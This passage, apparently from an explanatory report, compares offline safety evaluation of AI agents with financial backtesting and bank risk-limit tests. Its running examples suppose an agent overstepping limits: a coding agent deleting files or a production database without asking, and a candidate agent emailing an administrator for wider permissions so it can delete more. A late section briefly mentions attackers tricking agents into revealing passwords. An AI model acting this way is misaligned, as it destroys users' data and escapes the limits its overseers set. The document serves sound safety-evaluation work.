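The candidate has a 50% chance of deleting without asking in each disk-space case. If the logging agent's chance was 10%, each logged deletion gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. The four harmful deletions then count as 20, so the estimated harm rate is 20 in 1,000, or 2%. Multiplying the 4% of logged deletions that did harm by the candidate's 50% chance of deleting gives the same result. But the estimate is based on only four harmful deletions, and its standard error is about one percentage point.

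The method works only if the logging agent sometimes did what the candidate would do, a condition called overlap. If the logging agent had always asked instead of deleting, the log would contain no deletions and no harms, and the formula would estimate zero harm. This error is especially serious in a safety test because it makes a reckless candidate look harmless.

The average weight shows whether some of the candidate's behaviour is missing from the log. With full overlap, the average is about 1. If the logging agent always asked and the candidate asks half the time, each case has a weight of 0.5/1, so the average is 0.5 and half of the candidate's behaviour is missing. Bottou and colleagues bound the harm rate by assuming the worst about the missing part. Here that puts the rate between 0 and 50%, a range too wide to be much use. They also drop cases with very large weights and widen the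 bound to allow for what those cases might have contributed.

In Bottou and colleagues' own test, Bing randomly varied the minimum score that an ad needed for a prominent place on the page. Over five weeks it recorded 22 million pages, with the minimum mostly between about half and 1.7 times its usual level. The researchers used these records to estimate what would happen if the minimum fell by 18%. Ads shown, clicks and revenue on a second group of live pages with that setting closely matched the estimates. The estimates became much less certain outside the range that Bing had tried.

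Doubly robust estimators add a model that predicts harm. Let $\hat q(h,a)$ be the predicted chance of harm from action $a$. The estimate is the prediction for the candidate's own choices, plus a weighted correction for the errors that the prediction made on the logged ones:

$$\hat J_{DR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\sum_a \pi_C(a \mid h_i)\,\hat q(h_i,a) + w_i\left(H_i - \hat q(h_i,a_i)\right)\right]$$

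Suppose the model predicts a 3% risk of harm from an unasked deletion, when it was 4%, and no risk from asking. The prediction alone gives an estimate of 1.5%. The log contains one more harm than the model predicted, which with a weight of 5 adds 0.5%, so the total is 2% again. If the model has the right 4% but the weight is miscalculated as 3, the correction is zero and the estimate is still 2%. With both mistakes, the estimate is 1.8%. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011) explains that the estimate is accurate if either the model or the weight is, but warns that in practice either is rarely accurate. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2015) works out how errors in both affect the bias and the variance.

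### Long runs and free text

A run of many steps has a weight for each step, and the weight of the run is their product:

$$w(\tau) = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_C(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_L(a_t \mid h_t)}$$

The environment's own probabilities cancel out, so the company needn't know how its servers behave. Unfortunately, small differences between the agents multiply. The usual measure of the damage is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted runs that would be about as informative as the weighted ones:

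$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} \approx \frac{n}{E[w^2]}$$

Suppose a logging agent chooses evenly between two actions at every step, and a candidate picks one of them 66% of the time. The agents are fairly similar, and the mean squared weight per step is only about 1.1. If the steps are independent, the mean squared weight over 50 steps is $1.1^{50}$, or about 117, so 10,000 logged runs are about as informative as 85 runs of the candidate itself. Over 100 steps it is nearly 14,000, and the 10,000 logged runs are less informative than a single run of the candidate.

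Although the estimate remains unbiased in theory, it usually understates a rare harm and occasionally overstates it greatly, because nearly all runs have weights close to zero and a few have very large ones. Gonuguntla identifies this as an obstacle for coding agents, which often depart from the log at the first action after a change of model.

Real agents' probabilities differ by much more than 66% and 50%, because the agents write free text. Two agents may type the same command with its options in a different order, or one may write a short script instead, so the logging agent may have given the candidate's exact wording almost no probability. In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) calculated the weights for agents on four benchmarks, including simulated shopping and household chores, and found that they spanned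 roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude within a benchmark.

Even single replies are too long to reweight reliably. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) tried to evaluate several chat systems from one logging model's replies to 4,961 prompts. For systems that differed from the logging model, the effective sample size was below 1% of the log. For an identical copy, it was 26% when it should have been 100%, apparently because the probabilities they computed afterwards didn't match those at the time of writing. Smoothing the weights raised the effective sample size above 80%, but the resulting estimates put pairs of systems in the right order only 47% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Smoothing can't add replies that the logging model never wrote, so a high effective sample size after smoothing isn't evidence that the log overlaps with what another system would write.

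One way to avoid very large weights is to weight a few coarse decisions instead of words. In *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, Ozolcer and Bae (2025) reduced each turn of a deployed health coach to two choices: which tool to use, if any, and whether to answer briefly or at length. This almost eliminated very large weights. The estimates suggested that always using a tool would score best on average but would make things worse for users with low health literacy and high confidence. The study covered seven users and 280 rated turns, evaluated one turn at a time, and did not check the estimates live. Coarse categories have a further problem for the company, because "delete" covers deleting both a temporary folder and the production database.

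Better records would help a little. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) combines weighting with restored tool states. It replays each selected decision twice, once with the original action and once with an alternative. This requires an exact snapshot of the environment and an accurate record of the selection probabilities, and a company would have to start keeping both before it needed them.

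### When the agent moves the market

All of these estimates assume that what an agent does in one case doesn't affect the next. Bottou and colleagues include this assumption in their question, asking what would have happened "without incurring user or advertiser reactions". Their live check addressed the same question, since it assigned individual page views at random, regardless of who the user was. Neither the estimate nor the check covers the effects of advertisers changing their bids over the following weeks.

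Finance knows this problem as market impact. A simple backtest fills an order at the recorded price and then continues with the recorded prices, as if nobody had noticed. For small orders that is nearly true. A common approximation, the square-root law, puts the price change from buying $Q$ shares at

$$I \approx c\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{Q}{V}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the stock's daily volatility, $V$ its daily trading volume and $c$ a constant. *Strict universality of the square-root law in price impact across stocks* (2024), a survey of the Tokyo exchange, describes $c$ as being of order 1. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026) fits it to 178 days of trading in Apple shares and gets 0.69, or 0.34 after a correction for bias.

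Suppose a strategy gains 0.1% per trade in a backtest, on a stock with a daily volatility of 2%. With $c$ at 0.69, an order for a ten-thousandth of the day's volume moves the price by 0.014%, and the strategy keeps most of its gain. An order for a tenth of the volume moves the price by 0.44%. The fund pays about two thirds of that on average, because the price rises as it buys. This cost of 0.29% exceeds the gain, so the trade loses money. With the lower constant, the cost is about 0.14%, and the trade still loses money. For rapid trading, *Interpretable ML for High-Frequency Execution* (2023) adds that even a new order waiting in the queue can change how others trade, and that ignoring this effect overstates the strategy's performance.

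A more careful replay lets the order use up the shares on offer, but the later orders still come from the record. Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues (2019), in *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies*, inserted 200 large orders into such a replay, one at a time. The price jumped and then drifted back towards its recorded path. In a simulated market with 100 traders who could react, the price settled at a new level. *Conditional Generators for Limit Order Book Environments* (2023) explains that the drift occurs because the recorded orders come from people who never saw the price move, and those orders pull it back. Real prices seem to fall between these results. According to *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (2026), part of the impact fades over minutes to hours and the rest persists. Balch and colleagues don't claim that their simulation is more realistic than the replay, since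 its traders are crude and nobody can observe what a real market would have done without the order.

An agent's emails, edits and purchases change what the people around it do next, and a replay of another agent's logs leaves those changes out. Suppose the candidate emails an administrator at step 10 to ask for wider permissions. The logging agent never sent that email, so in the replay no answer comes and the permissions stay as they were. In live use the administrator may agree, and the candidate can then delete things it couldn't reach in the replay. The replay can also overstate the danger, if the email would have led the administrator to look at the run and stop it. Similarly, other engineers build on the code an agent edits, and a purchase uses up a budget that other teams were counting on.

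An administrator who might read one such request carefully may start approving them unread if 200 arrive each day. Neither a replay nor a live trial on 1% of the company's tasks would reveal this. Backtesters in finance can at least subtract an estimated cost, because the square-root law holds roughly across many stocks. There is no similar formula for the effect of an email, which depends on what it contains and who reads it.

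### World models and calibrated judges

If the log lacks the environment's response, a world model may be able to predict it from the history and the agent's latest action. The tool imitator that Williams and colleagues built at OpenAI is a world model with the advantage that it can run some commands for real. Liu and colleagues train theirs on logged runs alone. The candidate acts, the world model predicts a compressed version of the next observation, and the two alternate until the run ends. Another component predicts the reward, and the average reward over many such runs is the estimate of the candidate's performance.

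Liu and colleagues validated this against real runs on the four benchmarks. Most comparisons ranked five versions of one candidate, which replaced 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of its actions with random ones. The rank correlation between estimated and real performance averaged 0.82, while the best of the older estimators averaged 0.48. This is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy, because an agent that acts at random is much worse than one that doesn't. Correlations over five points are also imprecise, and on one benchmark the 95% interval ran from −0.91 to 1.00. The reward measured success at the task, not harm, and Liu and colleagues say that they tested rankings, not absolute values.

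Liu and colleagues steer the world model towards observations that fit the candidate's likely later actions. This helps with ranking, since removing the steering cut the rank correlation on the shopping benchmark from 0.90 to 0.30. But it raises a deeper worry about using the design for safety, because a real server's response to a command doesn't depend on which agent sent it or what that agent intends to do next. A world model steered this way could plausibly produce too few of the unexpected situations in which a candidate does damage.

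The accuracy of such models is also uncertain in general. In *From Word to World* (2025), language models given a few examples predicted simple text environments fairly well, but their accuracy levelled off at about 55 per cent on the open-ended shopping benchmark. Training them on transitions from the environment improved their accuracy. *EnvSimBench* (2026) observes that developers have widely assumed this accuracy without measuring it systematically. Its test covers environments with written rules and leaves those with implicit rules, such as an office, to separate validation.

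Calibrating a judge addresses only how replies are scored. After their weighting failed, Landesberg and Narayan had each chat system write new replies, and had both a cheap model, GPT-4.1 nano, and a more expensive one, GPT-5, grade every reply. They then used between 5% and 100% of the GPT-5 grades to convert the cheap scores into predictions of the expensive ones. Averaged over these settings, the converted scores put pairs of systems in the right order 94% of the time. The conversion also raised the share of 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value from zero to about 95%.

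Landesberg and Narayan checked a sample from each new system to see whether the conversion still held. It failed for a system they had told to be unhelpful, overestimating its quality by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. Without that check, the company would have had a precise but badly wrong estimate for the kind of agent it most needs to catch. The study used GPT-5's ratings as the true values, rather than users' ratings or records of actual harm. The check also tests only the average error, and Landesberg and Narayan note that a judge can pass it and still be wrong about rare, extreme cases, such as a deleted database.

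## How trading strategies did after their backtests

The formulas for the best of many backtests imply that a strategy chosen for its backtest will usually do worse afterwards. Several groups of researchers have checked this by comparing real strategies' backtests with their later results. Most of the strategies did much worse, but luck in the selection is only one reason.

### Amateurs and banks

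Quantopian was a website where members of the public wrote and backtested trading algorithms. *All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) tested 888 of these algorithms on at least six months of prices from after they were finished. The Sharpe ratio in the backtest explained less than 2.5% of the variance in the later Sharpe ratios. LeCompte's *In-sample vs. Out-of-sample Performance of 888 Trading Strategies* reports that algorithms with higher annual returns in the backtest tended to earn slightly less afterwards.

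The 2.5% looks worse than it is, because six months is too short to measure a Sharpe ratio well. An annual ratio estimated from half a year of returns has a standard deviation of about 1.4. If the algorithms' true ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5, even knowing every true ratio would explain only about 11% of the variance in the later results.

Risk was much easier to predict. LeCompte reports that volatility in the backtest explained 67% of the variance in later volatility, and that maximum drawdown, the largest fall from a peak, explained 34% of the variance in later maximum drawdown. This makes sense because volatility depends heavily on what an algorithm holds and how much it borrows, and the backtest shows both. A replay of an AI agent may likewise be fairly good at predicting how often the agent deletes files without asking, but much worse at predicting how often a deletion destroys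 something important.

Wiecki and colleagues also found that the more an author had backtested an algorithm, the further its later results fell short of the backtest. Overfitting would produce this pattern, though people who backtest heavily may also differ in other ways. A short test on new data can miss even a crude error. In a reply to the paper's announcement, one user explained how to win a Quantopian contest without a trading idea. The user searched the web for lists of the best-performing stocks of 2013 and bought those, which gave an excellent backtest because the stocks were chosen with hindsight (look-ahead bias). The algorithm also did very well in the contest's one month of new data, then did badly when the market declined.

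The sample has two weaknesses. Many of the authors were probably inexperienced, and the whole period was essentially one calm bull market with no crisis.

Professionals had similar trouble, so inexperience can't be the whole explanation. Antti Suhonen, Matthias Lennkh and Fabrice Perez studied 215 strategies that investment banks had promoted to clients. Alpha Architect's *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (2016) summarises the results. The banks generally couldn't change a strategy's rules after its launch, so the live results came from the same rules as the backtest. The backtests averaged 10.7 years and the live periods 4.6 years. The median Sharpe ratio was 1.20 in the backtests and 0.31 live, and the median fall in the ratio was 73%. LeCompte reports in *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products* that only 18 of the 215 strategies did as well live as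 in their backtests, and 65 had a negative live Sharpe ratio.

Performance fell over 30 percentage points more for the most complex strategies than for the simplest. That points to overfitting, since a strategy with more rules and settings gives its designer more versions to choose from. LeCompte cautions that markets may also have adapted to the strategies. Mathematical Investor's *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017) reports that the researchers started with a database of about 3,000 strategies and kept only those with enough data, so the sample could be unrepresentative. If banks withdrew their worst strategies early, the typical fall was larger than measured.

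### Luck, crowding and costs

A profitable pattern can also fade because other traders learn about it and buy the same stocks, which raises the price and leaves less profit for everyone. This is called crowding. *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (McLean and Pontiff, 2017) gives a way to separate the effect of crowding from luck.

"Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?" (McLean and Pontiff, 2016) examined 97 characteristics of companies, such as size or recent returns, that academic studies had found to predict stock returns. For each one, it calculated the profit from buying the fifth of stocks with the best predicted returns and betting against the fifth with the worst. It compared profits during the years covered by the original study, between the end of that study's data and its publication (56 months on average), and after publication.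 If a pattern was pure luck, its profit should disappear as soon as the original data ends. If traders learn the pattern from the published study, the profit should last until publication and then shrink.

The strategies' average profit was 0.58% a month in the original data. It was 26% lower between the end of that data and publication, and 58% lower after publication. McLean and Pontiff attribute at most 26 points of the fall to luck in the original data, because some traders had probably read drafts and begun using the strategies before publication. They attribute at least 32 points to publication itself. As evidence that publication reduced profits, they found that trading in the stocks involved increased afterward, and that post-publication profits were lower where the stocks were cheap to trade.

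Chen and Zimmermann (2022), in *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research*, point out that the time between the end of a study's data and its publication is short and the standard error is about 10 percentage points, so luck could account for anything from none to 46% of the original profit.

Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021), in *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, put more weight on overfitting. They rebuilt 72 published strategies and found that the Sharpe ratio fell by an average of 43% after publication. The year of publication explained 30% of the variation in the size of the fall, with larger falls for newer strategies. Either overfitting or traders exploiting the pattern could explain this, because newer patterns may be the product of more searching and traders may now react faster. Signs of overfitting explained another 15%: the number of operations needed to calculate the trading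 signal, and how much removing a few stocks or observations changed the backtest. Measures of how easily traders could exploit the pattern explained almost none of the remaining variation.

These results can be reconciled if crowding lowers the profit of nearly all published strategies by a similar amount. Crowding would then explain much of the average fall in profit but little of the difference between strategies.

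A developer could easily apply the removal test to an agent by dropping a random tenth of the replayed tasks, recalculating each configuration's violation rate, and repeating this 100 times. If the winning configuration keeps changing, the original winner's lead depends on a handful of tasks.

Trading costs can eliminate the profit from a pattern even when the pattern is real. Chen and Velikov (2023), in *Zeroing In on the Expected Returns of Anomalies*, examined 204 patterns. After they accounted for the gap between buying and selling prices, the decline in returns after publication and modern trading technology, the average pattern had an expected return of 0.04% a month.

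Investors have to decide how much money to put into a strategy before they know how it will do. In *Out-of-Sample Alphas Post-Publication*, Gonçalves, Loudis and Ogden (2025) estimated the best amount from data available before each strategy was published. With those amounts, the average alpha after publication, which is the return not explained by exposure to the overall market, was close to zero.

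### The replication dispute

Some researchers think the pessimism about published patterns has gone too far. Hou, Xue and Zhang had reported in 2020 that only 35% of such patterns gave a statistically significant return when tested again. Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023), in *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?*, arrive at 82.4%, and show how each change in method moves the figure:

| Change in method | Share of patterns that replicate |
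|---|---|
| Hou, Xue and Zhang's result | 35% |
| Longer sample, 15 more patterns, different portfolio construction | 55.6% |
| Leave out patterns that the original studies did not find significant | 61.3% |
| Test alpha instead of the raw return | 82.4% |
| Add a standard correction for multiple testing | 75.6% |
| Use a Bayesian model of all the patterns in place of that correction | 82.4% |

The largest step comes from measuring success by alpha instead of raw return. Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen argue that alpha is the right measure because an anomaly is by definition a return that market risk doesn't explain. For example, theory predicts that a strategy of buying low-risk stocks and betting against high-risk ones will have a positive alpha but a raw return near or below zero, so it would fail Hou, Xue and Zhang's test. This is a good argument, though Kelly and Pedersen work for AQR, an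 investment firm that may use similar strategies.

Chen and Zimmermann ask the narrower question of whether the original method, applied to the original data, gives the original result. For 207 predictors, it nearly always does. Many of these results are also too strong to be luck. In 74 cases, the average return was more than four times its standard error, which only about one worthless strategy in 16,000 would achieve by chance. Drawing on three large studies, they estimate that selective publication accounts for 10% to 15% of the original returns.

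That is far below the banks' 73%, but the two figures measure different things. The 73% covers everything that went wrong after launch, including crowding and bad luck. The academic studies also used simple, standardised methods and had about 27 years of data on average, which reduces the effect of luck. Chen and Zimmermann warn that their result may not hold elsewhere, because studies that forecast the whole stock market replicate poorly.

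All of this is consistent with McLean and Pontiff, because a pattern can replicate perfectly on the old data and still earn 58% less after publication. Similarly, if a second team reruns the software company's replay and gets the same violation rate, the first team probably calculated it correctly, but the rate in live use could still differ.

### One strategy, five programs

A backtest's result also depends on the program, or engine, that simulates the trades. Yin, Miki and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting*, ran 15 strategies through five engines on the same stock prices from 2020 to 2024. When trading was free, all five gave identical results. With trading costs, total returns differed by less than 0.75% between any two engines for 12 of the strategies. The largest difference reached 3.71% for a strategy that replaced its whole portfolio every month at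 a high cost per trade. Each strategy's Sharpe ratio had the same sign in all five engines.

These differences are small partly because Yin and colleagues had already fixed or excluded the faulty engines. One popular engine, Backtrader, divided the user's commission rate by 100 by default. It also rejected purchases that were to be funded by sales later in the queue. Before the repairs, its result for the strategy with free trading was off by 97%, presumably because of the rejected purchases, since there was no commission to miscalculate. Another engine stopped after 62 of the 1,258 trading days without reporting an error.

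The software that replays an agent's logs can fail in the same ways. If it silently cuts long runs short, it will miss any violation that would have come later, and the agent will look safer. The free-trading case is a useful check because its correct answer doesn't depend on the engine. The equivalent for a replay is to feed the logged commands back in and confirm that they end in the logged state, much as Gonuguntla checks return codes before letting a new model take over.

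### Trading agents and their settings

Language models now trade too, and their operators have begun to publish records. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes two fleets of cryptocurrency agents that operated between February and August 2026. In the first, 3,505 agents using the same Qwen model traded 12 memecoins (joke currencies) with their users' real money for 21 days. In the second, users created more than 500 agents to trade futures, mostly with pretend money at live prices. Users of both fleets could write instructions and set five sliders, including ones for risk and trading frequency.

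In the second fleet, the settings strongly influenced what the agents did. Each extra level on the risk slider was associated with about 0.4 more leverage, which is the size of a position relative to the money behind it. Median leverage was 5 both in calm markets and in the most volatile ones, where the same leverage is much more dangerous. The agents saw a list of the three contracts that had risen most, and they chose the third-ranked contract 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which wasn't on the list. This is good evidence that the list itself affected their choices, because the third and fourth contracts differed little except in whether the agents saw them.

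Telling the agents to think about risk didn't help. In some trades, the agent calculated how far it was from liquidation, the point at which the exchange forcibly closes a losing position. It chose the same position sizes in these trades as in the others, and 5.8% of them ended in liquidation, compared with 1.2% of the others.

Barton and colleagues conclude that settings and surrounding software shaped behaviour more than the model's reasoning did. The evidence that settings matter is strong, but the evidence that they matter more than the model is weaker. The first fleet used a single model, and on one day in July another model ran 86 of the second fleet's 91 active agents. When nearly all agents use the same model, it can't explain much of the variation between them. People who choose a high risk setting may also write bolder instructions, so some of the effect attributed to the setting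 may come from the instructions.

In a replay of 416 recorded situations, three models made trading decisions of almost equal quality but differed in consistency. When researchers required a trade and repeated each situation three times, Claude Fable 5 changed its choice in 35% of cases, while two Qwen models did so in 90% to 95%. The average score couldn't show this difference because all three models picked trades about as well as chance.

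The live comparisons were also noisy. Groups of agents with identical instructions ended up about $3,500 apart, so a smaller difference between two versions of the instructions is not evidence that one is better. A replay also needs a control arm to show how much results vary when the instructions are the same.

The most important result for safety is that 128 of the second fleet's 205 liquidations came from agents that followed price trends and had the trading frequency set to the maximum. These agents held about 11% of the positions. Their liquidation rate was roughly 18%, compared with 1.4% for the other agents. A replay of the same model with moderate settings would probably have missed most of the danger. The simulated exchange closed losing positions later than the real one would, so the true rates may be higher.

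The software company could make this mistake by replaying its candidate with default permissions and standard instructions. Suppose a few engineers, whose agents do a tenth of the work, have turned off the confirmation step for deletions. The company would then learn little from the replay about the agents most likely to destroy data. To avoid this, it should replay each task with the settings its engineers actually use, including how the software displays files and tool results. It should also test the riskiest combinations of settings separately, because a random sample may contain few of them.

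Copying the sliders may not be enough for a faithful replay. In Barton and colleagues' first fleet, the sliders limited what the written instructions could make an agent do. In the second fleet, which had the same five sliders, written instructions often overrode the frequency setting. A replay therefore also needs the same software around the model, including the same rules for which instruction takes precedence.

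### Rivals and attackers

All of these studies measure profit or trading losses, and profits shrink as rivals copy a strategy. A coding agent's habit of deleting files won't fade just because people know about it, since nobody makes money by copying it. Developers therefore shouldn't apply the 58% or 73% declines from finance to safety results, because part of each decline comes from this competition. Another part comes from selecting strategies whose backtest results were lucky, and that effect also applies when a developer chooses an agent configuration for its low violation count.

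Deliberate attacks are different because attackers adapt. A trader who exploits a known pattern makes it less profitable, but an attacker who finds a message that tricks an agent into revealing a password can keep using it until someone fixes the flaw. The attacks in the company's logs were also aimed at the agent that produced those logs, so a candidate that resists all of them still hasn't faced an attacker who has studied it.

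## Regime shifts and the backtesting of bank risk limits

Bank supervisors use backtests to check a claim about danger, which is closer to an AI developer's problem than the profits of trading strategies. The claim is a bank's value at risk (VaR), the loss that the bank expects to exceed only rarely over a set period. If a bank puts its one-day 99% VaR at 100 million Swiss francs, it claims that it will lose more than that on about one trading day in 100:

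$$P(L_t > \mathrm{VaR}_t) = 0.01$$

where $L_t$ is the loss on day $t$. A day with a larger loss is a breach.

Banks can calculate this limit with a kind of replay. According to its *Registration Document* (2009), UBS applied each market move from the previous five years to the positions it held at the end of the day. Five years is about 1,250 trading days, so the 99% limit lies near the 13th-worst result. Supervisors then compare the limit with what the bank lost the next day. They call this a backtest, so in banking the word means checking a forecast against live results. An AI developer could do the same by using a replay to predict how often its agent will break a rule, then counting violations after release.

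### The traffic-light test

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, through which national supervisors agree on common rules, set out its test in 1996, when it still spelled the city Basle. Under the Basle Committee on Banking Supervision's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), the test works like this:

1. At the end of each day, the bank calculates its one-day 99% VaR.
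2. The next day, it records a breach if it loses more than that.
3. Every quarter, it counts the breaches over the last 250 trading days, or about a year. An accurate limit produces 2.5 on average.
4. The count puts the bank in a green, yellow or red zone.
5. In the green zone nothing happens. In the yellow zone the bank must hold more capital unless it can show that its model is sound. In the red zone the increase is automatic.

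The committee chose the boundaries from binomial probabilities, which assume that breaches are independent. Its figures give these chances of landing in each zone:

| Zone | Breaches in 250 days | Accurate limit | Breached twice as often as stated | Breached three times as often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| Yellow | 5 to 9 | 10.8% | 53.1% | 65.1% |
| Red | 10 or more | 0.03% | 3.0% | 22.1% |

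A bank whose limit fails twice as often as the bank states therefore has a 44% chance of a green result. The committee knew this, and used three zones because no single cutoff would catch most bad models without also failing many good ones. With a longer record of 1,000 days and boundaries set the same way, the bank would be in the green zone only about 10% of the time.

This weakness may be tolerable for a bank, because if daily results follow a normal distribution, a limit only 12% too low would double the number of breaches. But an agent that deletes twice as many databases as its developer claimed does twice the harm. The test also needs far more data when the harm is rarer. If the software company claims that its agent deletes a file unasked in one task in 10,000, it needs 25,000 live tasks to expect 2.5 deletions. Even then, an agent that deletes files twice as often as claimed would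 get a green result 44% of the time.

### Testing the rate and the timing

The traffic light is a rule for supervisors. Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, gave a formal test of whether the breach rate is correct. For $x$ breaches in $T$ days and a stated rate $p$, it compares how well the stated rate and the observed rate explain the count:

$$LR = -2\ln\frac{(1-p)^{T-x}\,p^{x}}{(1-x/T)^{T-x}\,(x/T)^{x}}$$

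At the 5% level, the limit fails if this number exceeds 3.84. With 250 days and a stated rate of 1%, the limit passes if it is breached one to six times. It fails with zero breaches, because that suggests it is too cautious. A limit that is breached twice as often as stated passes about 76% of the time, so the formal test is no better than the traffic light at catching this error.

Neither method accounts for when the breaches happen. Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating interval forecasts*, objected that most evaluations checked only the average rate, and proposed also testing whether breaches are independent. The independence test compares how often a breach follows a breach with how often one follows a quiet day. Suppose a bank has four breaches in 250 days, all on consecutive days. The bank is in the green zone, and its Kupiec statistic is 0.8, well below the threshold of 3.84. But three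 of the four breach days were followed by another breach, compared with one of the 245 quiet days, so the independence statistic is 23.5, far above the same threshold. Christoffersen also combined this test with a test of the rate, and Ziggel, Berens and colleagues call the result a test of conditional coverage.

Four large losses in a row can use up a bank's capital before it has time to sell assets or raise money. Clustered losses also suggest that the limit reacts too slowly when conditions change. Timing matters for an agent's errors too. Wrongly deleting ten files over a year may be a nuisance, but an agent that deletes ten in one afternoon could remove both a database and its backup.

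The current rule, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Internal models approach*, keeps the 99% limit, the 250 days and the three zones, though the yellow zone is now called amber. It doesn't require a test for clustering. The rules published by the Bank for International Settlements now base banks' capital on expected shortfall instead of VaR. Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst cases, so it reflects the size of extreme losses.

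The rule also covers individual trading desks. A desk may no longer use the bank's own model to set its capital if it has more than 12 breaches of a 99% limit in a year, or more than 30 of a 97.5% limit. These thresholds are lenient, since the probabilities in the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* imply that a desk breaching its 99% limit on 5% of days, instead of the intended 1%, would have 12 or fewer breaches about half the time.

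Under the rule, a day counts as a breach if the bank can't calculate its result or its limit for that day. This would suit agent replays well, because a developer who counted every crashed or truncated run as a violation would have a strong reason to fix the replay software.

### A calm record and a turbulent market

These tests treat the breach rate as fixed. A two-state model shows what happens when it varies. Suppose the market is either calm or turbulent. A calm day is followed by a turbulent one with probability $a$, and a turbulent day is followed by a calm one with probability $b$. A breach occurs with probability $p_C$ on calm days and $p_T$ on turbulent days.

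With $a$ at 0.1% and $b$ at 1%, calm lasts four years on average and turbulence lasts 100 trading days. If $p_C$ is 0.5% and $p_T$ is 15%, a calm year has about one breach, which puts the bank in the green zone, and a typical turbulent spell has 15, which puts it in the red zone even though the model and the bank's method are the same.

Now suppose the bank has a record of $n$ calm days with $x$ breaches. The probability of this record, given that it starts in the calm state, is

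$$(1-a)^{n-1}\,p_C^{\,x}\,(1-p_C)^{n-x}$$

The turbulent breach rate $p_T$ does not appear in this formula, so the record fits a rate of 50% as well as one of 15%. More calm days make the estimate of $p_C$ more precise but don't help estimate $p_T$. They also give a little information about $a$. If turbulence began every 16 months on average, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing 1,000 calm days in a row, so even four calm years can't rule out fairly frequent turbulence.

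An analyst can estimate $p_T$ from calm data by assuming, say, that turbulent days are like calm ones with moves three times as large. That assumption may be sensible, but calm data can't confirm it. The software company has the same problem if its logs come from a year in which its services worked normally. A million tasks from that year are weak evidence about how the candidate agent would behave during a week of outages, when commands time out and engineers are in a hurry.

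UBS's results followed a similar pattern. FX Markets' *VAR exceptions rise in third quarter* reports that the bank's breaches in the third quarter of 2007 were its first since 1998. The bank's own reports give the later totals:

| Period | UBS's breaches | Expected from an accurate 99% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 to June 2007 | 0 | about 21 |
| July to September 2007 | 16 | 0.6 |
| October to December 2007 | 13 | 0.6 |
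| January to September 2008 | 25 | 1.9 |
| October to December 2008 | 25 | 0.6 |
| January to March 2009 | 2 | 0.6 |

Before the crisis, the limit looked too cautious, if anything. Eight years without a breach would have failed Kupiec's test for having too few breaches, and a supervisor might well have taken that record as a sign of safety. Losses then exceeded the limit on about one in four trading days in a single quarter.

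UBS blamed extreme market moves and hedges that stopped offsetting the positions they were meant to protect. It added that a model using five years of history reacts slowly to a jump in volatility. The 50 breaches of 2008 happened even though UBS had taken its illiquid US mortgage positions out of the regulatory VaR at the start of the year.

The regime shift was not the only cause. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008) found that UBS didn't know the extent of its exposure to risky American mortgages until August 2007 and had too much confidence in its risk controls. UBS also had to make its model distinguish more finely between types of credit risk. A limit can fail because the world changed or because the bank misjudged what it owned, and the number of breaches alone doesn't show which.

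In its 1996 document, the Basel Committee accepts that a major regime shift could cause many breaches for a single reason, and lets a supervisor respond by simply requiring the bank to update its model. It restricts this response to the most extraordinary circumstances, presumably because any bank would want to blame the market for a bad year. A developer whose agent does more harm than predicted will be tempted to use the same excuse. A regime shift may explain why the forecast failed, but the safety claim was still wrong unless its conditions of use had excluded the new situation.

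### When using the model causes the shift

Some regime shifts happen because people use a model, unlike the fall in American house prices, which came from outside UBS's risk model. In August 2007, several funds that traded stocks by computer lost money rapidly. They bought some stocks and bet against others in roughly equal amounts, so that general market moves would cancel out. *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) cites press reports that some of the most consistently profitable funds lost between 5% and 30% in the first half of August. The worst losses began on 7 and 8 August, when the stock market as a whole hardly moved.

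Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer said the bank had seen 25-standard-deviation moves several days in a row. Under a normal distribution, a single daily loss of that size has a less than 1 in $10^{137}$ chance of occurring. The sensible conclusion is that the distribution estimated from past data no longer applied.

Khandani and Lo suggest that at least one large fund had to sell its positions quickly, perhaps to cover losses on mortgages. Other funds had built similar portfolios using similar methods, so the sale moved prices against them. They cut their positions to limit their losses, which moved prices further. On 10 August prices largely recovered, but funds that had already sold missed part of the recovery.

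The strategy's popularity had made this possible. As more money went into it, profits per trade fell, and funds borrowed more to keep their returns up. Khandani and Lo simulated a simple version that buys yesterday's worst-performing stocks and bets against the best. It showed no sign of stress during the market turmoil of August 1998, because there were fewer similar funds then. A backtest that included that crisis would therefore have been reassuring.

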